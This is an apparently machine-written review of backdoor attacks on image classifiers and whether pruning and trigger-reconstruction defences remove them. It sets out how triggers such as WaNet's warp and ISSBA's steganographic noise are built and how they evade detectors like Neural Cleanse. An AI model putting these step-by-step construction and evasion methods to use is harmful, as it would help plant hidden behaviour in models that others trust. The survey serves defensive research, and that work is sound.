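# Whether invisible and sample-specific backdoor triggers survive model repair

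## Backdoors, kinds of trigger, and how repair is measured

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model and that appears only when the input carries a particular change, called the trigger. The model classifies ordinary images about as well as similar models do, but it assigns images with the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance. The threat is practical because few users of neural networks train them from scratch on images they collected themselves. Most download finished models, pay someone else to do the training, or take pictures from the web, and each of these gives a stranger some influence over what the model learns.

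A user who suspects a backdoor can attempt model repair, which means changing the trained weights to remove the backdoor while keeping the model's other abilities. The first triggers were small visible patches. Later attacks use changes that are hard to see or that differ from one image to the next. Their inventors designed them to evade the defences that existed at the time, but that doesn't mean they survive repair better than patches do.

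### Planting a backdoor

The standard example is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg began with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in a second version, a small pattern of bright pixels there. They first checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no clean image could activate the backdoor. Then they picked a random share of the training images, added copies carrying the trigger, gave those copies the label they wanted the model to output, and trained the network on the mixture without changing its architecture. Training favours weights that use the bright pixel as a cue because the pixel perfectly predicts the attacker's label.

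BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network mislabel one digit as another. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Someone who tests such a model on held-out clean images has no reason to reject it.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the attacker labelled stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. The three resulting models misclassified between 90% and 94% of the stop signs with the trigger, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90% achieved by a model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The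 model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In that experiment, some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. Pruning methods are designed to find and remove such neurons. The trigger also still worked after the final layers of a backdoored model were retrained to recognise Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. So a backdoor can survive some retraining, at least when the earlier layers stay frozen.

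### What the attacker controls

BadNets plants its backdoor through the training data, but Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training and returns the weights. They used a little of that control, adjusting the step size and batch size in some MNIST runs to get training to converge. Later work distinguishes attackers who can only alter the training data from those who control the training itself.

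In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker supplies some of the training examples and has no other access. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, cannot see the rest of the training set, and can add only a few images. In a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images, about 50 poisoned images made a pair of glasses work as a trigger more than 90% of the time. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, was below one in ten thousand. Benchmark experiments usually use a much higher rate, often 5% or 10%.

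In a training-controlled attack, the attacker trains the model and delivers the finished product. This allows designs that would otherwise be difficult or impossible. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced the Input-Aware attack, which trains the classifier together with a second network that generates the triggers, and each adapts to the other. Some authors use the wider term "supply-chain attack", which also covers editing the weights directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes more unusual attacks that flip single bits in the memory of the machine running the model.

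Repair starts from a finished model, so a defender can try it in either situation. But an attacker who controls training has more ways to shape the weights that the defender later prunes, so an apparent difference between triggers can easily come from a difference in the attackers' strength.

### Two distinctions between triggers

People often talk about "invisible, sample-specific" triggers as if this were one property. It is two, and they come apart.

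Backdoor triggers differ in whether a person would notice them and whether they are the same for every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) formally defines sample-specific attacks. If G(x) is the poisoned version of an image x, and T(G(x)) is the trigger it contains, the attack is sample-specific when T(G(x)) differs from T(G(x′)) for any two different images x and x′.

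Six attacks recur throughout the literature on repair. Their classification below follows *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences.

| Attack | Change to the image | Visibility | Across images | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch at a fixed place | Visible | Same | Training data |
| Blended | Faint overlay of a fixed picture | Invisible | Same | Training data |
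| ISSBA | Noise that hides a text string | Invisible | Sample-specific | Training data |
| WaNet | Slight, smooth warp | Invisible | Sample-specific | Whole training |
| BppAttack | Reduced colour palette | Invisible | Sample-specific | Whole training |
| Input-Aware | Pattern generated for each image | Visible | Sample-specific | Whole training |

Two rows, Input-Aware and Blended, break the expected pattern. Input-Aware is sample-specific, but nothing in its training keeps the generated trigger faint, and Wu and colleagues describe the result as "often highly visible". For Blended, Chen and colleagues form the poisoned image as αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the clean image, k is a picture such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and the blend ratio α sets how strongly k shows. The same k is used every time, but with a small α it is supposed to escape notice.

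Both labels are less clear-cut than the table suggests. In this literature, "invisible" often describes what the designer was aiming for. Li and colleagues measured the largest change each trigger made to any pixel in ImageNet photographs, on a scale from 0 to 255. It averaged about 236 for BadNets, 83 for ISSBA and 23 for Blended. Blended is much the subtlest by that measure, but Li and colleagues note that its triggers are still quite obvious on dark backgrounds. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) asked people to tell backdoored images from clean ones. The testers misjudged 38.6% of WaNet's backdoored images, 8.7% of those with patches and only 1.4% of the blended ones.

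Whether a trigger is visible also depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may prefer a small α for the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, and a larger one during the attack, because success rises with α. Papers also test different triggers under the name Blended. Li and colleagues used a nearly transparent white square in one corner, not a picture spread over the whole image. So it isn't surprising that papers disagree about which attacks are visible. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, classify Blended as visible and Input-Aware as invisible, the opposite of the table in both cases.

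The second distinction is similarly loose, because "trigger" can mean either the operation applied to an image or the resulting pixel changes. WaNet applies one fixed warp to every image, but the pixel changes differ because the warp moves different content in each. WaNet is usually considered sample-specific, which treats the pixel changes as the trigger rather than the warp. Applied strictly, that reading would make Blended sample-specific too, since blending changes an image x by α(k − x), which depends on x. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the picture k itself as Blended's trigger. The conventional classification is therefore based on the pixel changes for WaNet but on how those changes are produced for Blended.

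A more informative test is to put the trigger made for one image on another. Input-Aware trains the classifier to ignore such mismatched triggers by including some images that carry another image's trigger but keep their true label. Nguyen and Tran report that their Input-Aware model then correctly classified 88% of images with a borrowed trigger on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 97% on traffic signs. ISSBA has no such training. When Li and colleagues swapped its triggers between images, the attack worked on 23.3% of ImageNet photographs but on 98.1% of images in a face recognition dataset, so ISSBA's triggers for faces are almost interchangeable even though they all differ. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because faces resemble one another.

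Of the six attacks in the table, three of the four sample-specific ones require control of training, while neither of the two with a fixed trigger does. If the sample-specific attacks behave differently under repair, either the trigger or the training procedure could explain the difference. ISSBA is a particularly useful comparison because it is the only sample-specific attack of the six that works by data poisoning alone.

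### What the defender has to work with

Most repair methods assume that the defender has full access to the model's weights and a small repair set of clean, correctly labelled images. The repair set is usually 1% to 5% the size of the training data, or 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. This is too few to train a good replacement from scratch, which is why repair is worth attempting. Some methods need less data, and one pruning method, CLP, uses only the weights and needs no images.

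The defender does not have the trigger, and often does not know the target class or whether the model has a backdoor at all. Researchers can test a repaired model with the trigger because they planted it, but a real defender can only measure how the model performs on clean images, and must decide when to stop pruning or retraining without knowing whether the trigger still works. A published success therefore shows that a method removed the backdoor under certain settings, but it is weaker evidence that a defender without the trigger would have chosen those settings.

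### Measuring a repair

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR with as little loss of clean accuracy as possible.

Abbasi and colleagues define ASR over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a model that has no backdoor and classifies every image correctly would therefore score an ASR of about 10%. If testers leave out the target-class images, a model without a backdoor scores close to zero.

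A repaired model can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. Recovered accuracy, which Wu and colleagues abbreviate R-Acc, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. Suppose a repair lowers ASR to 2% and recovered accuracy is 50%. The attacker can now rarely force the target class, but the model assigns 48% of the triggered images to some other wrong class, so anyone who knows the trigger can still make it fail. If the test excludes images of the target class, ASR and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of these other errors.

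To rank many repairs at once, Wu and colleagues use the defense effectiveness rate (DER), which they take from an earlier paper on fine-tuning:

DER = (max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, clean accuracy drop) + 1) / 2

Both drops are fractions between 0 and 1. For example, if a hypothetical repair lowers ASR from 99% to 1% and clean accuracy from 94% to 91%, the drops are 0.98 and 0.03, and DER is (0.98 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.975. If another hypothetical repair lowers ASR from 100% to 44% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, the drops are 0.56 and 0.02, and DER is (0.56 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.77.

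A repair that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, so 0.77 is only a little more than halfway from there to a perfect score of 1, and the trigger still works on 44% of inputs. DER also treats a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy as equally valuable, which few users would. It depends on how strong the attack was before repair, so completely removing a backdoor that had an ASR of 80% cannot score above 0.9. Because DER ignores recovered accuracy, Wu and colleagues add a second score, the robust improvement rate, which has the same form but replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in recovered accuracy. For judging whether a particular trigger survived, ASR and clean accuracy side by side are usually more informative than any single score.

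### The two main comparisons

Papers that introduce an attack typically test it against a few defences of the authors' choosing. Two larger studies test many attacks against many defences under the same settings.

BackdoorBench is the broader benchmark. In its 2024 version, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 (100 classes), the German traffic sign collection GTSRB (43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They also used four architectures: three convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Defences that fine-tune the model received clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The benchmark covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, out of 15,360 in a complete grid. One likely reason for the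 gap is that several pruning methods rely on batch normalisation layers, which not every architecture has. Some of the 16 defences filter the training data or alter the training itself instead of repairing a finished model, so their scores don't show whether a backdoor survives repair.

Xu and Koffas's comparison is narrower but covers more recent methods. They ran 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, nine of which repair the model, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. The other eight detect backdoored models or triggered inputs, or intervene during training. The main experiments use a single architecture, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, with smaller runs on GTSRB and on 200 classes of ImageNet. Most defences that need clean data received 1% of the training set, and two received 5%. Xu and Koffas report ASR and clean accuracy instead of DER, and they count an attack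 as having failed once its ASR drops below 60%. The attack in the second invented case failed by that rule, although its trigger still works almost half the time.

This second study covers five of the six attacks in the table. It omits ISSBA, so evidence about that attack has to come from BackdoorBench and from papers on individual methods. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Xu and Koffas took their code for four of the nine repair methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, from BackdoorBench. They also had a stake in the outcome, since they used the 12 existing attacks as baselines for their own new attack, which they designed to withstand repair.

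## How warping and steganographic triggers work, and why inspection misses them

BadNets pastes the same few pixels onto every image, and a defender can hope to find those pixels. WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack apply a procedure to the image instead, so the change depends on what the image already contains. People often overlook such changes, and the first tools for finding triggers could not represent them. Later tools can represent them, but their results are mixed.

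### How WaNet builds its warp

WaNet moves the pixels of an image slightly without adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran chose this approach because they believe people readily spot things that don't belong in a picture but are bad at spotting small changes in its geometry. They ruled out plain shifts, rotations and changes of perspective because ordinary photographs already vary in these ways, so a clean picture could look just like a triggered one. The warp therefore bends different parts of the image in different directions, but smoothly enough to look natural.

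The attacker makes one warping field, M, and uses it for every image, both in training and in the attack. M holds a horizontal and a vertical offset for each pixel of the new image, which together give the point in the original image where that pixel gets its colour. If the point falls between pixels, the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones.

The attacker builds M in five steps:

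1. Spread k × k control points evenly over the image, and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each, one per direction.
2. Divide all these numbers by their mean absolute value.
3. Multiply the results by a strength setting, s.
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the control points.
5. Clip the offsets so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.

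Suppose the grid is 2 × 2 and the horizontal numbers are 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. Their mean absolute value is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. The mean used for scaling also includes the vertical numbers, so assume theirs is 0.4 too. Dividing the horizontal numbers by 0.4 gives 2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying by s = 0.5 gives 1.125, −0.375, 0.375 and −0.125. The average displacement at the control points is now 0.5, as it would be for any other random draw. So s sets the average strength of the warp, and the random numbers determine only its shape.

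In their main experiments, Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5. They describe the effect as almost invisible when k is below 6 and s is below 0.75. But if either setting is too small, the warped images look so much like clean ones that the network treats them as clean images with wrong labels, and the ASR falls. The random choice of warping field hardly affects the ASR. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different field, had an average ASR of 99.4%, with a spread of about 0.2 points.

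### Why WaNet also trains on wrong warps

Networks trained only on clean images and images warped by M reach high clean accuracy and a high ASR, but Nguyen and Tran found that they learn pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp itself. Resampling an image leaves faint traces in its fine detail, which are presumably easier to learn than a particular pattern of displacements.

This shortcut made the backdoor detectable by Neural Cleanse, an early detection method that looks for a small pattern that sends every image to a given class. For the class "airplane" in a clean CIFAR-10 model, it produced a large shape resembling an airplane. For a WaNet model that had learned the artefacts, it produced only some scattered points, an unusually small pattern that revealed the backdoor.

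The remedy, called noise mode, is to train on warped images that should not activate the backdoor. Each training image had a 10% chance of receiving the warp M and the attacker's label, and a 20% chance of receiving M with random noise added to the offsets while keeping its true label. The other 70% stayed clean. Resampling traces now appear in both kinds of warped image, so they no longer predict the attacker's label, and the network has to recognise M itself.

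The resulting CIFAR-10 model assigned 99.55% of correctly warped images to the target class. It gave 93.55% of noisily warped images their true label, close to its 94.15% accuracy on clean images. The pattern Neural Cleanse produced for "airplane" now looked similar to the one from a clean model.

Noise mode changes only images and labels, so someone who only supplies data could in principle use it. But at these settings they would have to alter 30% of the training set, and Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who runs the whole training process.

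### How ISSBA hides a string

ISSBA borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images. Li and colleagues followed the design of StegaStamp, a system for hiding hyperlinks in photographs. The design pairs an encoder with a decoder, and the two networks train together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a short text string and outputs an image that should look the same. The decoder receives only this output and learns to recover the string.

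Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities: the squared difference between the two images (weight 2.0), an estimate of how different they would look to a person (1.5), a third network's score for how artificial the output looks (0.5), and the error in the recovered string (1.5). The last term makes the encoder embed a readable message, because without it the encoder could do best by leaving the image unchanged.

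The attacker then needs only the encoder. They hide one string, such as the target class's name or number, in a share of the training images, relabel those images as the target class, and hand over the dataset. The victim trains a classifier normally. The classifier has no decoder and never receives the string as text, but it learns to associate the encoder's traces with the target class. On 200 classes of ImageNet, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 99.5% when 10% of the training images carry the trigger, and above 95% when 2% do.

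The encoder adapts its noise to each image, but one image's trigger can still work on another. In the swapped-trigger test, borrowed triggers usually failed on ImageNet but nearly always worked on faces. Another experiment suggests that the triggers have something in common even on ImageNet. Li and colleagues ran the encoder on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes, and gave the results to their backdoored classifiers. The ImageNet classifier assigned all of them to the target class, and the face classifier assigned 99.9%. The rates were the same for images of random noise, but this is weaker evidence because a classifier might put all such images in one class even without a trigger. The classifiers seem to respond to a kind of trace that the encoder leaves in almost any image, so in that sense there is one trigger to look for, although its pixels vary from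 image to image.

### Input-Aware and BppAttack

Input-Aware's training on mismatched triggers closely resembles the noise mode in WaNet, which the same authors published a year later. In both attacks, the classifier trains on correctly labelled images with slightly wrong triggers, so it learns to respond only to the exact trigger. In Input-Aware, a trigger is exact only if the pattern was generated for the image that carries it. Li and colleagues object that Input-Aware requires the attacker to control the training loss (the quantity that training minimises), which makes it less of a practical threat than an attack that requires the attacker only to supply data.

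BppAttack reduces the number of colours in an image. Images normally store the red, green and blue values of each pixel on a scale of 256 levels. The attacker rounds these values to fewer levels and then applies dithering, which passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas don't break up into visible bands. With eight evenly spaced levels, for example, a value of 100 becomes 109, and nearby pixels come out slightly darker to compensate. In *BAN*, a paper on backdoor detection, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that the attack exploits weaknesses of human vision. The change at each pixel depends on its original value and on the errors passed on from its neighbours, so the attack uses no separate pattern.

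### How invisible the triggers are

The best evidence on what people notice comes from WaNet's user study. Nguyen and Tran took 25 images of traffic signs and made a backdoored version of each with WaNet and with four earlier attacks. For each attack, they explained to 40 people how it worked and what to look for, then asked them to pick out the genuine images from a mix of the 25 originals and the 25 backdoored versions. People misclassified 28% of all images, clean and backdoored, in the WaNet set and at most 7.7% in the set for any earlier attack.

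Guessing would be wrong on 50% of the images, so the participants could still often tell warped images from clean ones. They marked 61.4% of the warped signs as backdoored but only 17.4% of the clean ones. In one warped image that many people caught, a round sign was not quite round, and in another a straight edge curved slightly. Traffic signs may be an unusually hard case for WaNet because people know what shape they should be. Warping might be harder to spot in a tree or an animal, or in a sign if the viewer hasn't been told about warping.

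For ISSBA, Li and colleagues measured pixels instead of asking people. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when an image has changed less:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values. On ImageNet, PSNR was 27.2 for ISSBA, 25.6 for BadNets and 45.8 for Blended. Solving the PSNR formula for MSE and taking the square root gives a typical change of about 11 levels for ISSBA, 13 for BadNets and 1.3 for Blended on the 0–255 scale. By this measure, ISSBA distorts an image nearly as much as BadNets' white square does.

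These numbers don't directly measure what a person would see. The square that Li and colleagues used for BadNets covers less than 1% of the image, while ISSBA spreads its change over the whole image, where texture can mask it. They used an equally small square for Blended, so its high PSNR partly reflects how little of the image it changes. They say that ISSBA's images look natural, and their printed examples support this, but this is weaker evidence than a study like WaNet's. Neither paper compares WaNet with ISSBA, so we can't tell from them which is harder to notice.

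### Neural Cleanse and the triggers it can express

Someone who downloads a finished model may never see a triggered image. Trigger reconstruction is an attempt to find the trigger from the model alone, with the help of some clean images. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, was the first method of this kind, and many later ones use the same basic formula. For each class y, it searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

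L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ|m|

Here x is a clean image and f is the model. The mask m determines how much the pattern t replaces the image at each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss L is low when the model assigns the altered image to class y, while λ|m| penalises large masks. The same m and t have to work for all the clean images, so the goal is to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to class y.

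Neural Cleanse then compares the masks of all classes. In a clean model, getting every image classified as an airplane, or as any other class, requires changing many pixels. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, a few pixels are enough for the target class. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 75. The median size is 67, and the median distance from it is 4.5. The smallest mask is 55 below the median, or about 12 times the median distance. Neural Cleanse uses this ratio, up to a constant factor, as its anomaly index, and Nguyen and Tran treat a value above 2 as the sign of a backdoor.

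These searches follow the model's gradient, making many small changes to m and t, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, suggests that this works because a backdoored model's output often changes little around inputs that carry the trigger. The search therefore doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

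But Neural Cleanse can only find triggers that its formula can at least roughly express. BadNets triggers fit the formula exactly. Blended triggers also fit, even when they cover the whole image, because setting m to α at every pixel gives (1 − α)x + αt, which is how Blended makes its images. This may be why Neural Cleanse handles Blended well even though it favours small masks.

WaNet doesn't fit Neural Cleanse's formula, because each new pixel depends on nearby pixels of the original, whereas the formula mixes the original pixel with a fixed colour. BppAttack makes some pixels brighter and others darker depending on their values, and a fixed pattern can't do this consistently across images. For Input-Aware and ISSBA, a mask and pattern could describe the trigger of a single image, but Neural Cleanse requires one pair that works for every image. WaNet, BppAttack and ISSBA also change much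 or all of the image, so the preference for small masks steers the search away from them.

Tests by the attacks' inventors fit this explanation. Neural Cleanse did not flag the WaNet model on any of the four datasets that Nguyen and Tran tried, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the backdoored model had a lower anomaly index than the clean one. Li and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recovered patterns similar to the white-square trigger used for BadNets and Blended, but only meaningless patterns for ISSBA.

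Heatmaps miss these triggers for a similar reason. Grad-CAM, a standard visualisation tool, highlights the regions of an image that most influence the model's answer. A patch trigger shows up as a hot spot, while WaNet's heatmaps look like those of a clean model. Li and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did not highlight any trigger region for ISSBA.

### Searching in features and transformations

Since these attacks evade one particular description of a trigger, defenders have tried broader ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked inside backdoored networks for something that all triggered images share. They reasoned that to work on any image, a trigger must override whatever else the network detects there. They picked out the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images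 produced similar values on these neurons, and clean images did not. This held for WaNet and Input-Aware as well as for BadNets.

That finding appears to conflict with the original account of WaNet. Nguyen and Tran tested whether the network's internal features separate warped images from clean ones, and the two groups overlapped completely on their statistic. They suggested that WaNet has no small group of dominant backdoor neurons. But groups that overlap on one statistic can still differ clearly on a few well-chosen neurons, and Wang and colleagues used the trigger itself to choose their neurons.

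Their detector, FeatureRE, has to find such neurons without having the trigger. It trains an image-to-image network to imitate the unknown trigger while searching for a mask over the model's features. When FeatureRE replaces the masked features of clean images with the average produced by the imitation trigger, the model should choose the target class. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the masked features must vary little across images, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if, for any class, this replacement makes the model choose that class on more than 80% of images.

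Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack, with ten clean images per class. It flagged 18 of the WaNet models and 19 of the Input-Aware models, with one false alarm in each test, for accuracies of 93% and 95%. K-arm, a more efficient relative of Neural Cleanse, found only nine of the WaNet models and two of the Input-Aware models. For ISSBA, FeatureRE flagged four of five backdoored ImageNet models and none of five clean ones, which is encouraging, but the test was too small to conclude much.

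A year later, a largely overlapping group took a different route. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applied them to a transformed version of the image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. With a suitable φ, a warp or a reduced palette might become a simple patch. The defender doesn't know which φ is suitable, so Unicorn trains two networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and t. It requires that applying φ and then φ⁻¹ roughly restores an image, that the triggered image still resembles the original, and that the trigger works whatever other features are present.

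On CIFAR-10, Unicorn's reconstructed triggers caused a WaNet model to classify 99.95% of images as the target class and a BppAttack model to do so for 99.33%. The rates for Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers were 61.9% and 55.8%. The eight attacks in the main experiments did not include Input-Aware or ISSBA.

A reconstructed trigger that works doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because a flexible search can exploit weaknesses in clean networks too. A defender also needs to know how often the method "finds" triggers in clean models. Xu and Koffas report that Unicorn has a high false positive rate and tends to name every class as a target, even in models trained only on clean data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* presents Unicorn as a robust solution and cites an average success rate of 95.60% for its reconstructed triggers, but that average comes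 from backdoored models and doesn't measure false alarms.

BTI-DBF starts with the features of clean images, which a defender can study directly. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) first look for a mask that divides the model's features into two groups. The model should classify clean images correctly using the "benign" group and wrongly using the rest. They then train a network to alter images slightly so that the benign features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for every class and took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of Unicorn's time.

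The comparison used ten CIFAR-10 models per attack, each trained with a different target class, and five runs of every method on each model. The table shows how often each method identified the right target class. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
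| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

The results for Neural Cleanse confirm what the attacks' inventors reported. Those for FeatureRE are hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it detected 18 of 20 WaNet models. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how the two groups trained the attacked models or tuned FeatureRE than from scoring or a shortage of clean images. FeatureRE's inventors counted a model as detected if any class looked like a target, while Xu, Huang and colleagues required the correct class. But FeatureRE rarely flagged clean models, so it probably wasn't just picking classes at random in the backdoored ones. The later test also supplied more clean images, 2,500 instead of 100.

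Each of these papers reports the best results for its own method. It is reasonably clear that reconstruction can work for WaNet and Input-Aware, but it is unclear how reliably it would work for a defender with an unfamiliar model. BTI-DBF's near-perfect scores come only from backdoored models, so they don't show how it behaves on clean ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found that BTI-DBF can fail on BadNets, the oldest trigger, despite the 100% in the table. Its first step doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the mask can grow until it labels every feature as benign. They fixed this by adding a penalty on the mask's size. They also argue that BadNets changes the model's features less distinctly than attacks like WaNet do, which makes it harder to find by searching feature space. If so, whether a trigger is hidden depends on the search method, since a search over pixels finds patches but misses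 warps, and a search over features can do the reverse.

More recent evidence also suggests that defenders can detect ordinary WaNet models. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) tested DeBackdoor, a detector that looks for trigger settings with a high attack success rate (ASR). It flagged WaNet models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but missed versions that Riaz and Yu had trained to have a low ASR.

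Attackers can also design backdoors to evade a search over features. Wang and colleagues added a training term that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 98% for plain BadNets. The change also lowered the model's clean accuracy by about seven points. The new attack by Xu and Koffas evaded detection with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Of 20 models poisoned at a 5% rate, Neural Cleanse flagged five, BTI-DBF three and FeatureRE none.

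### Which repairs need the trigger

Failing to find the trigger hinders repair only when the repair method relies on the trigger. Unlearning, for example, fine-tunes the model on images that carry the reconstructed trigger but are labeled correctly, as one version of BTI-DBF does. Defenders can also try to remove the reconstructed trigger from incoming images, although *REFINE* (2025) argues that this approach has intrinsic limits.

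FeatureRE includes a repair that reverses the sign of the neurons in its reconstructed mask. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this lowered WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.17% to 0.04% and Input-Aware's from 92.44% to 0.38%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Xu, Huang and colleagues got nearly the same results for these two attacks, even though FeatureRE had usually identified the wrong target class in their detection test. Apparently, a reconstruction can be unreliable for identifying the target and still locate the right neurons. The repair did much worse on other triggers in their test, leaving an ASR of 35% for BadNets and 100% for BppAttack.

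Most repair methods don't need to reconstruct the trigger. Of the nine that Xu and Koffas compared, only the unlearning version of BTI-DBF does. I-BAU, a fine-tuning method, searches for input changes that mislead the model but doesn't try to recover the attacker's trigger. The rest prune or fine-tune without guessing what the trigger looks like. Xu and Koffas point out that a defender who reconstructs a trigger has no guarantee that it is the real one, a problem avoided by methods that don't reconstruct the trigger.

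Evading Neural Cleanse therefore does not automatically protect WaNet and ISSBA from repair. Li and colleagues offer a separate reason to expect some protection. They suggest that a network needs only a few independent neurons to recognise a simple, fixed trigger, and that a defender can prune those neurons without much damage. A sample-specific trigger is more complicated, so it may use more of the neurons that the model needs for its ordinary work, and their ISSBA models withstood an early pruning method. FeatureRE's results are evidence against this for WaNet and Input-Aware, because changing a small share of the neurons in one layer disabled both backdoors.

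## Pruning: removing the neurons that carry the backdoor

In a convolutional network, defenders usually prune whole channels, which papers on backdoors often call "neurons". A channel is one filter and the map of outputs it produces. Pruning sets the filter's weights to zero so that it no longer responds to the image. If a few channels carry the backdoor and do little else, a defender can remove them and lose almost no clean accuracy.

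Those channels are hard to find without the trigger. Four methods appear in most comparisons, and each relies on a different clue. Much of the disagreement about whether WaNet and ISSBA resist pruning arises because tests used different clues.

### Fine-Pruning: channels that clean images leave dormant

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the finding that some neurons in BadNets models respond only to the trigger. Such neurons should be nearly silent on clean images, and a defender does have clean images. The method has four steps:

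1. Run the repair set through the model and record the average output of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the channel with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue in this order until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

Pruning typically passes through three phases. It first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) stay the same. It then removes channels that respond only to the trigger, and the ASR falls. Finally, it reaches channels needed to classify clean images, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops.

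Liu and colleagues tested pruning alone on backdoored models for faces, speech and traffic signs. The ASR fell sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. A defender can't observe the ASR, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops. When pruning stopped at a 4% drop in clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

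Liu and colleagues added the fine-tuning step because they also found a way to evade pruning. An attacker who controls training can make the backdoor use the same neurons as the clean task, so the backdoor neurons are no longer dormant on clean images.

### ANP: channels that a little noise can switch on

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs a model's neurons rather than its input images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model at the same ε. In most of those errors, they classified the image as the attacker's target class, although no image carried the trigger.

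For example, suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 1.0 from a clean image and has a bias of −1.2. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, noise can raise the weighted input to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.72. The neuron now outputs 0.68, as if the trigger were present.

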